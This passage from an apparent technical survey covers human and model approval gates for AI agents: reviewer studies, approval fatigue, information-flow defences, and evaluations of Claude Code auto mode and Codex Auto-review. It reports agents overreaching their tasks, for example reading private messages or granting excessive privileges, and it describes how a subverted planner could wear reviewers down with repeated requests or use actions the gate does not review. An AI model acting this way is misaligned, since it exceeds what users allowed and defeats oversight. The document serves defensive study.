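|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
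| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as the log, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The screen in the last row showed the action's consequence in plain words, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It also highlighted the events behind that statement, but the reviewer had to decide whether the action broke the user's restriction.

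Showing reviewers the exact arguments helped, but they still approved 43.3% of the harmful proposals. Tying an approval to one exact call prevents the planner from substituting another, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer understands the call being approved.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen, which organises the information, reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the consequence screen may have made no difference to harmful approvals. It saved about five seconds per decision. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful proposals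 with each screen.

The approval rate for legitimate proposals matters because a reviewer could avoid every harmful approval by refusing everything. That rate fell from 91.7% with the simplest screen to 85.8% with the consequence screen, so the extra caution also blocked some useful work.

These percentages probably don't carry over to ordinary use, where harmful proposals are much rarer. If one proposal in 1,000 were harmful and reviewers with the consequence screen behaved as they did in the study, they would refuse about 187 legitimate actions for every harmful one they stopped. Few offices would tolerate that, so reviewers would presumably become more lenient and let more harmful proposals through. The participants were also unpaid volunteers judging invented scenarios, and Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance. The study is better evidence about which screens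 help than about how often a working reviewer would make a mistake.

### Actions that go beyond the task

An agent can propose unwanted actions even when no one is attacking it. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a short simulation of a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks, and Yan calls them overreach.

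One group of participants decided on every action. For a second group, a language model had already allowed eight of the actions, and participants decided on the other ten, which included all the overreach. A third group wrote standing rules before the simulation began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four consequences, such as spending money or accessing private information.

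| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when the system asked | All overreach that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| A model, then the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| The participant's standing rules, then the participant | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent proposed an action. Deciding calmly in advance could have protected them better. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because a participant approved them when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

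The 66.8% figure comes from an exploratory comparison and covers only actions that people's own rules sent back to them. Someone who strongly objected to the assistant reading private messages could choose "never" and would not receive that request. The people who did receive it may therefore have been more lenient to begin with.

But this selection can't explain the whole gap. Under standing rules, 60.4% of all overreach actions ran, whichever rule covered them, compared with 40.3% when participants decided every time. That difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the smaller difference from the model-assisted group did not. The study can't show why people approved more. Perhaps those who had just written rules assumed that any action still sent to them for approval was acceptable.

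Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, and 88.2% of those who decided every time approved it. Without that action, the approval rates are 32.4% for people who decided every time and 60.7% for those with standing rules, so people with standing rules still approved more. Some approvals contradicted what people had said before the simulated day. "Ask" rules sent participants 56 requests for things they had said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24 of them.

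No real money or data was at stake, which may have made participants more relaxed. They reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, including the one that let through the most overreach. Staff confidence in a company's approval system is therefore not evidence that the system protects them.

### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention.

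Let *h* be the share of proposals that are harmful, *u* the chance that a reviewer approves a harmful one and *b* the chance that they approve a legitimate one. The overall approval rate is

> *A* = *hu* + (1 − *h*)*b*.

Suppose 1% of proposals are harmful and the reviewer approves 93% of the legitimate ones. The overall approval rate, *A*, is 92.1% if the reviewer catches every harmful proposal and 93.1% if the reviewer misses them all, so it barely reflects how much protection the reviewer provides. A reviewer who caught every harmful proposal and approved every legitimate one would have an approval rate of 99%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts in a coding session probably concern routine commands that the user wants.

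Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently don't approve everything it proposes. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they notice danger.

Researchers can measure *u* directly only if they know which proposals are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

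About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command when it came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two groups were different people, but the difference is consistent with attention declining with repetition.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making an automated reviewer the default. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and they might have been more careful with their own files. But even if the true refusal rate were three times as high, reviewers would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

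### Evidence from everyday use

Many users avoid making the decision. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Six reports had both problems.

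An approval prompt can show too little or too much for the user to judge it well. Like a build command, a request to run a named setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In another case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the approval request displayed a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched it again. A user who didn't know the shell well would have struggled to tell whether the commands did anything else.

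In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. Another said that with a three-hour deadline, he would read nothing and ship the code if it worked.

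These are self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are. But the habits they describe are a sensible way to ration attention. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Many said they would never grant access to sensitive data.

Examining only surprising requests works well against an agent's ordinary mistakes, which often look odd. It is less reliable against an attacker, who can choose a request that looks expected. The file for the auditor had a familiar recipient and fitted the user's task, so a reviewer using this approach would probably approve it.

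### Fatigue, habituation and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Tiredness, time pressure and habituation all contribute to it. Habituation means that people respond less to a signal that keeps turning out to be harmless, so even a well-rested manager can approve a request without reading it because the last 200 like it were fine.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect the very first request a reviewer sees. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related problem called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. An approval prompt creates this situation because the agent has already decided what to do and the reviewer only has to agree.

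Security researchers studied similar behaviour long before AI agents, and Hossain and colleagues review some of their findings. In 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs by habit when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens shown when they installed an app. A 2013 field study of browser security warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Felt was more encouraging. It found that a warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design, so poor attention to prompts is partly a design problem.

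Agents make the reviewer's task harder than these older systems did. A browser warning concerns one website, but an agent's request may depend on dozens of earlier steps. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the reviewer is usually also the user, who is trying to work while checking the agent's accuracy and predicting the consequences of its actions. Under this load, people look for shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests.

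Skill can decline along with attention. As a system handles more of the work, its operator gets less practice and is least prepared when something goes wrong, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. An office manager who used to process every invoice would know what the printing firm normally charges, but after a year of approving the assistant's proposals might not notice an unusual amount. Mitchell and colleagues raise this concern about agents based on emerging evidence and decades of research on other automated systems, but they have not measured it in people who approve agents' actions.

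The best evidence on changes over several months comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests, or proposed code changes, from AI agents. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's history to 36.8% in the later half. The changes were larger when the researchers divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience.

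| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Better code from the agents could explain much of this. Developers updated the agents during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They argue for habituation partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would also need fewer comments, so this pattern fits both explanations.

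Other results count against some alternative explanations. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers wrote fewer comments when they reached the requests, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the requests were waiting longer in a queue.

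The reviewers may have correctly learned that agents usually produce acceptable code. But reduced scrutiny would be a weakness at a security gate, because an attacker can wait until the reviewer trusts the agent.

### Repeated requests

A subverted planner can respond to a refusal by asking again. As with repeated injection attempts, if each decision is independent and the reviewer approves a harmful request with probability *q*, the chance of at least one approval in *n* requests is

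> 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

The table applies this formula to the error rates of Hossain and colleagues' best and simplest screens, and to a hypothetical reviewer who makes a mistake only 1% of the time.

| Chance of approving one harmful request | After 3 requests | After 10 requests | After 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 24.2% | 56% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 55.0% | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

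Single-use approvals ensure that one mistake releases only one action. For the invoice assistant, though, one large payment to the attacker may be enough.

The independence assumption is unrealistic. The 24.2% is an average across people and scenarios, and some reviewers are more careful than others. In an extreme case, 24.2% of reviewers would approve every harmful request and the rest would approve none. The chance that a randomly chosen reviewer approves at least one of three requests would then remain 24.2% instead of rising to 56%. A manager who refuses a strange payment may also become suspicious and stop the assistant altogether.

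Repetition can also make later requests more likely to succeed. The planner can reword a refused request, add a more convincing reason or wait until the manager is busy. It can also send a long series of harmless requests first. The attacker loses nothing by doing this, and the manager becomes less attentive. The two user studies didn't test repeated attempts at the same harmful action, so the 56% and 91% figures illustrate the risk and aren't forecasts.

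### Asking less often

Yan's experiment suggests that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better decisions. Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. Overreach, which deserved a refusal, made up about 52% of the prompts for people with standing rules and 39% for people who decided every time, but the people with standing rules approved a larger share of it. Fewer prompts should still help if repetition weakens attention, and the decline in refusals during Anthropic's longer sessions supports this. Yan's whole session took about 11 minutes, so it is weak evidence about whether fewer prompts would help someone who has been approving actions all day.

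Standing rules also didn't reliably save time in this short session, once Yan included the time spent writing them. They helped most when they settled a question in advance. "Never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions without relying on anyone's attention, though they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. For private information, "never" would have stopped all the overreach without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote their rules, so it was understandable that most kept the choice open.

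Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. Yan suggests that after a user has repeatedly approved messages to one person, the system could propose a rule allowing messages to that person, while still asking about anyone new. The user would have to confirm the rule. This matters because a run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a lasting preference, as Salerno and colleagues point out. Without confirmation, a system that learned from such approvals would turn them into permanent permissions.

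Another approach is to combine many small decisions into one. With YoloFS, the user reviews all the changed files at the end instead of approving each command beforehand. The manager could similarly review the day's proposed payments in one sitting, before any of them runs. The manager might still skim a list of 40 payments, so this would work best if the list highlighted new payees and changed account numbers.

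### Limiting the number of requests

A gate can also stop accepting proposals after a set number of refusals. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automated reviewer stops the model and escalates to a person after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

For human reviewers, the formula suggests that the limit on refusals must be very low. With an error rate of 24.2% and independent decisions, stopping after the first refusal keeps the chance of a harmful approval at 24.2%. The chance rises to 56% if the limit is three refusals and to 99.6% if it is twenty. A limit on refusals also doesn't prevent the planner from tiring the manager with harmless requests, so the gate needs a separate limit on the total number of requests.

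Strict limits on refusals interrupt legitimate work, since people refuse proposals for many ordinary reasons. The company could apply a strict limit to refused payments and a looser one to refused emails. An attacker could trigger the limit to stop the assistant, but a subverted planner can stop working anyway, so the limit gives the attacker little new power.

### Showing better evidence

Of these remedies, showing reviewers fuller evidence has the strongest experimental support, but the evidence takes time to read. A reviewer would need about 55 minutes to make 100 decisions at 33.2 seconds each, compared with 27 minutes at 16.3 seconds. Participants also rated the two most detailed screens as much more demanding than the simplest one. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time,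 fatigue or too much information. Detailed screens are therefore practical only if a company also keeps the number of requests low.

Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen takes its facts from a trusted record of what the agent did, never from the agent's own account, which an attacker could control. That record can still be incomplete, and a confidently worded but wrong summary could strengthen automation bias, so they link each statement to the events behind it and show where evidence is missing. They haven't yet tested whether reviewers notice a wrong summary. They also cite a study by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a better display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence.

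For the invoice assistant, the most useful evidence may be a single comparison, such as "This account number differs from the one used for the firm's last 14 payments." That gives the manager a reason to phone the firm. With the full invoice and the planner's explanation, the manager would have more to read and might miss the change.

### Making the reviewer think first

Mitchell and colleagues argue that some friction is useful because it interrupts automatic approval. According to the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy, they propose that users state their reasons or assumptions before approving an action, though not for every small matter. The manager might have to enter how they checked a new account number before the gate accepts the approval. A manager who hasn't checked it would have to check it or write something false.

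Asking reviewers to state their reasons has some support from other uses of AI. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which reports that design features that push people to think for themselves can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. But the experiments on approval screens by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan didn't include this step, so its effect on harmful approvals is unknown. Reviewers could also get used to the text box and type "checked" every time. The step makes most sense for rare and costly actions, such as the first payment to a new account, where an extra minute matters little and the reviewer hasn't developed a routine.

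Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many of an agent's requests, and asking a second person to inspect some decisions after a long run of approvals. If two people each independently approved 24.2% of harmful requests, both would approve the same one about 6% of the time. But a misleading screen would probably mislead both of them, so the benefit would be smaller unless the second person checked a different source, such as the supplier's original contract. Yu and colleagues haven't tested these measures. A company could test them by occasionally inserting a harmless request that staff ought to refuse, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and recording how many people approve it.

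## Approving by rule or by model instead of by person

People approve many proposals they should refuse, so developers have looked for ways to ask them less often. A fixed rule can approve an action if the data behind it is safe, or a second language model can review each proposal. Both reduce the number of approval requests, but they affect the guarantee very differently.

### Labels for source and audience

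A payment of £1,840 may be the manager's own request or the result of an injection, and the tool call can look identical in both cases. Information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning formalised in 1976, can tell them apart because it attaches labels to data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a blog post on using the technique in agents, describes three steps:

1. Label the data. Everything the agent takes in receives an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, such as a list of the people who may read it.
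2. Propagate the labels. Anything derived from several sources inherits the strictest combination of their labels.
3. Check before acting. Before each tool call, a policy engine uses the labels to allow the call, block it or ask a person.

If one source has integrity *i*₁ and permitted readers *R*₁, and another has *i*₂ and *R*₂, anything derived from both has the label

> (*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂),

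where *i* is "trusted" only if *i*₁ and *i*₂ both are. Taint tracking is the integrity half of this. An invoice from outside the company is untrusted, so once the planner has read it, everything the planner outputs is untrusted too. The rule has to be this broad because nobody can determine which parts of the context influenced a language model's choice.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) highlight two policies that they consider sufficient for most tools. Under the trusted-action policy, a consequential action runs without approval only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context and its important arguments are trusted. Under the permitted-flow policy, the agent may send data only to people already allowed to read it. A tool that sends data needs to satisfy just one of these policies, so a user can still choose to share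 a private document with someone new.

Suppose the manager types "pay the printing firm the £1,840 we agreed". The account number comes from the company's own supplier register, and the assistant hasn't read any invoices, so the payment runs without an approval prompt. If the manager instead asks the assistant to pay whatever invoices have arrived, the planner has to read them, so the payment fails the trusted-action policy and the gate refers it to the manager.

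Microsoft illustrates the confidentiality half with an example that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One from Priya previews the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't authorised to see them yet. After the agent has read both emails, its reply may go only to people permitted to read both. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the agent could send it automatically.

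### CaMeL and FIDES

In the simplest version of this scheme, reading one web page taints the planner's context, and every consequential action after that needs approval. Simon Willison's dual LLM pattern, from 2023, avoids this by never showing untrusted text to the planner. Code stores the text in a variable, and the planner refers to the variable by name. If the agent needs a fact from the text, a second, quarantined model with no access to tools extracts it.

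CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines this pattern with labels. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe it, a privileged model writes the whole plan from the user's request alone, and an interpreter runs it. The quarantined model extracts values from untrusted documents, and the interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a policy written as ordinary code allows or denies the call based on its contents and labels.

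For the invoice assistant, the plan might be to find the printing firm's latest invoice, extract the amount and pay it to the account on file. An injection in the invoice could make the quarantined model return £9,840 instead of £1,840. It couldn't add a second payment or change the payee, because the plan already fixes the number of payments and who receives them. The policy determines whether the assistant may pay an amount taken from an untrusted document.

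Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. AgentDojo is a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted injections.

To stay secure, CaMeL can't let the plan depend on what the tools return. A user can't ask it to "do the tasks on my to-do list", because the planner would have to read the list before writing the plan. The interpreter also has to be correct for this security to hold, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing its restricted form of Python with a language designed for security.

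*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives the planner three ways to handle untrusted text. The planner can leave the text in a variable, get an answer in a fixed format from a quarantined model, or read the text itself, which taints its context. Reading the text makes the to-do list possible, but the gate then restricts what the agent can do about each item.

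With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues switched the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against all the planners they tested, including FIDES, so hiding text from the planner wasn't enough alone. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 16% more using the reasoning model o1, because the checks blocked it less often.

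### Counting the approvals that remain

Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers have usually judged these systems unfairly, by comparing a protected agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that effectively has unlimited permission. In practice, developers put approval prompts on the undefended agent, so the comparison should include the number of prompts.

They propose two measures. Let *v*(τ) be the number of tool calls in a run τ that the policy doesn't allow, each of which would need a person's approval. For *n* tasks with runs τ₁ to τₙ,

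> human-approval load = Σ *v*(τᵢ), over the completed tasks
>
> TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*(τᵢ) ≤ *k*) ÷ *n*.

TCR stands for task completion rate. Suppose an agent completes one task with no approvals, completes another with two, and fails a third after five requests. Its load is 2, its TCR@0 is one third, and its TCR@2 is two thirds.

Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, which adds three things to FIDES. The planner receives the labels and policies, so it can plan around them. It must justify reading untrusted text before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse a document, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action.

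The table shows the results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. The basic agent asks before every consequential action.

| Agent | Human-approval load | Completed with no approvals (TCR@0) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Most of the reduction in prompts came from labels and from hiding untrusted text, and Prudentia added little to FIDES on this model. The difference was larger with o4-mini, where Prudentia's load was 19.2 and FIDES's was 36.8, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

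On WASP, a benchmark in which an agent posts comments or upvotes posts on simulated websites, injected instructions diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. These tasks suit the design unusually well, because the agent can post a comment without reading anyone else's.

The AgentDojo figures come from runs without attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any injected action sent to them for approval. This is optimistic, given how often real reviewers approve harmful proposals. The assumption matters more with endorsement, because a manager who endorses a long email without noticing one injected line has approved whatever the planner does as a result of that line. Separate approvals would give the manager another chance to notice.

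### What a rule can still guarantee

For an action that runs without a person, the guarantee becomes relative to the policy:

> If a consequential action *a* runs, then either the policy allowed *a* with the labels it had, or a person approved *a*.

An attacker who controls an invoice can't change its label by rewording it, because the label depends on where the text came from.

This guarantee is weaker than the original in one respect. Kolluri and colleagues trust the planner and assume that attacks arrive only through outside data. If someone had tampered with the model itself, it could propose a fraudulent payment while its context was still clean. The trusted-action policy would allow the payment, whereas an approval gate would hold it. Rules that don't depend on the context, such as the company's limit on payments, would still apply.

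The labels also have to be right, and the tracker must never lose one. Microsoft worked with GitHub on a connector that labels everything in a public code repository as untrusted and everything in a private one as trusted. That is a sensible default, but if an employee pasted a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the agent would treat it as trusted and nobody would see an approval prompt, as with a misclassified tool.

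The labels do not prevent every leak. Costa and colleagues show that taint tracking can enforce safety properties and explicit secrecy, a limited form of secrecy that covers data flowing into a message but not what an observer could infer from whether the agent sent a message at all. They consider this enough to stop most practical injections.

Labels also can't catch an honest mistake. If the planner misreads the manager's request and proposes paying £18,400, the policy allows the payment because every input was trusted. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks.

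These systems are starting to reach products. Microsoft includes FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool has experimental support that covers only some tools.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Coding agents run so many different commands on so much outside text that label rules would often require approval. Their makers have mostly turned to a model reviewer instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether each proposal runs. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

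Most actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic, read-only tools run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project, because developers can review the edits later through version control. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode also suspends any user rule it recognises as allowing arbitrary code, such as "allow every Python command", because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip review.

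The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes two things from its input:

- The agent's own messages, because the agent could argue that an action is safe or that the user has already agreed to it.
- The results of tool calls, because this is where injected text enters. If a file tells the agent to upload a password, the classifier never reads the file, but it can still tell that the user didn't ask for the upload.

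The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a value came from. If the agent proposes cancelling job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or made up its name. Anthropic tried including the missing text, and the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Given only the tool calls, without user messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

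The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reconsiders the same input with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic published these error rates for the classifier, which at the time ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Real overreach missed (52 actions) | Invented data theft missed (1,000 attempts) |
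|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it raises the share of real overreach that the classifier misses from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to have the project's history overwritten, but the classifier could treat the remark as permission.

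Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier with invented examples, then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from patching known cases.

### Codex's Auto-review

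OpenAI's equivalent in Codex has a narrower job, because the sandbox already contains most of what the agent does. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers describe a typical set of 10,000 actions. The sandbox handles 9,280 of them, and a reviewing agent examines the other 720, which a person would otherwise have had to review. It approves 713 and refuses seven. After four of the refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

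| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to leave the sandbox, and calls to connected tools that need approval |
| What it receives | User messages and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and relevant tool results |
| What it does not receive | The agent's messages and tool results | The agent's hidden reasoning |

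Codex's reviewer can therefore check where a job name came from, and OpenAI says it can also look things up itself without changing anything. But it reads text that an attacker may have written, which Anthropic's design avoids.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer missed 9.7% of invented overreach cases. It missed 0.7% of injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads, but 9.8% when the set also included deletions and tampering. The researchers thought many of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. These numbers aren't comparable with Anthropic's because each company wrote its own tests.

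A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse it again if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of refusal.

### Tests by outsiders

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests about managing software systems in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope wasn't, and checked 253 resulting actions individually. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped.

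Part of the problem was that the gate covered only some of the ways an agent could produce the same effect. The classifier never reviewed 36.8% of the actions because they were edits to project files. When agents had to clean up old files and the usual command was missing, they often edited the files that record the system's state. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions it should have blocked in those tasks. Version control can restore an edited file, but it can't reverse what another program has done after reading it.

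The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately wrote ambiguous requests. Their test targets the classifier's judgment of how far a user's consent extends, which Anthropic had described as a weakness.

Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since the April test, but the gap in coverage remains. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which used version 2.1.288 for its experiments in October, notes that file operations already allowed in the working folder still skip the classifier.

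*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, shows how much weight the classifier gives to the user's words. When an instruction to make a certain call was in the system prompt, auto mode allowed some calls and refused others. When the same instruction was in the user's message, it allowed every call tested. Users would mostly want this, but it means the approval is only as reliable as the claim that the user wrote the message, and people do paste text from other sources into their requests.

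Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts with Codex's Auto-review and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. The Codex result suggests that a reviewer can stop about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The Claude result is weak evidence about auto mode, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without it. Trajectory Labs also left out the companies' own browser protections, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

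### From a guarantee to a probability

Suppose a model reviewer *M* receives a proposed action *a* and some context *c*. The gate can still ensure that

> if *a* runs, then *M*(*a*, *c*) = allow.

This is as firm a statement about the code as the original guarantee. But "allow" now shows only that a neural network gave a particular output, not that anyone with authority wanted the action or that it satisfied a rule someone could have checked in advance. We can therefore no longer claim that a harmful action can't run, only that it probably won't.

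An attacker can also influence that probability. A subverted planner chooses *a*, and because *c* includes earlier tool calls, it chooses part of *c* as well. Removing the agent's messages and tool results reduces the attacker's influence but doesn't eliminate it. The average miss rate on a test set is therefore not an upper bound, as with attacks on the planner. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect systems of this kind to ever provide deterministic guarantees.

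Repeated attempts add to the risk. If attempts were independent and each had the 7% miss rate from Apollo's attacks, an attacker would have about a 20% chance of succeeding within three tries and a 77% chance within twenty. Three and twenty are the numbers of refusals at which auto mode stops.

### Why a model reviewer may still be the better choice

A model reviewer only has to be better than the person it replaces. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode's block rate also stayed about the same through long sessions.

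These commands were clearly dangerous, unlike the ambiguous ones Ji and colleagues used, so the 89% probably reflects favourable conditions. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But people choose their own mode, and those who approve manually may be doing riskier work.

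When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it conceded that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully examines every action. It still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Model reviewers can also catch mistakes that label rules would allow. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked the action, which plainly exceeded the request. A label rule would have allowed it if only the employee's request had shaped it, because every label would then have been trusted.

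A company can use both a model and a person to approve its most important actions. If the model can only refuse, and a person must still approve whatever it lets through, the original guarantee holds in full, because a mistaken "allow" from the model can't release an action by itself. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86.4%. Together they would have missed 10.4%, because the testers would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. This arrangement saves the manager few prompts, so it suits payments better than routine shell commands.

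## Harm through ungated actions, text and sequences of permitted steps

Suppose every part of the invoice assistant's gate works and the office manager never approves a bad payment. A subverted planner can't move money or send email, but it still chooses what to read, fetch and propose, what to write in the notes, and what to tell the manager. Nobody approves those choices, and the harm they can do depends mostly on what the company left ungated.

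### A database deleted without a prompt

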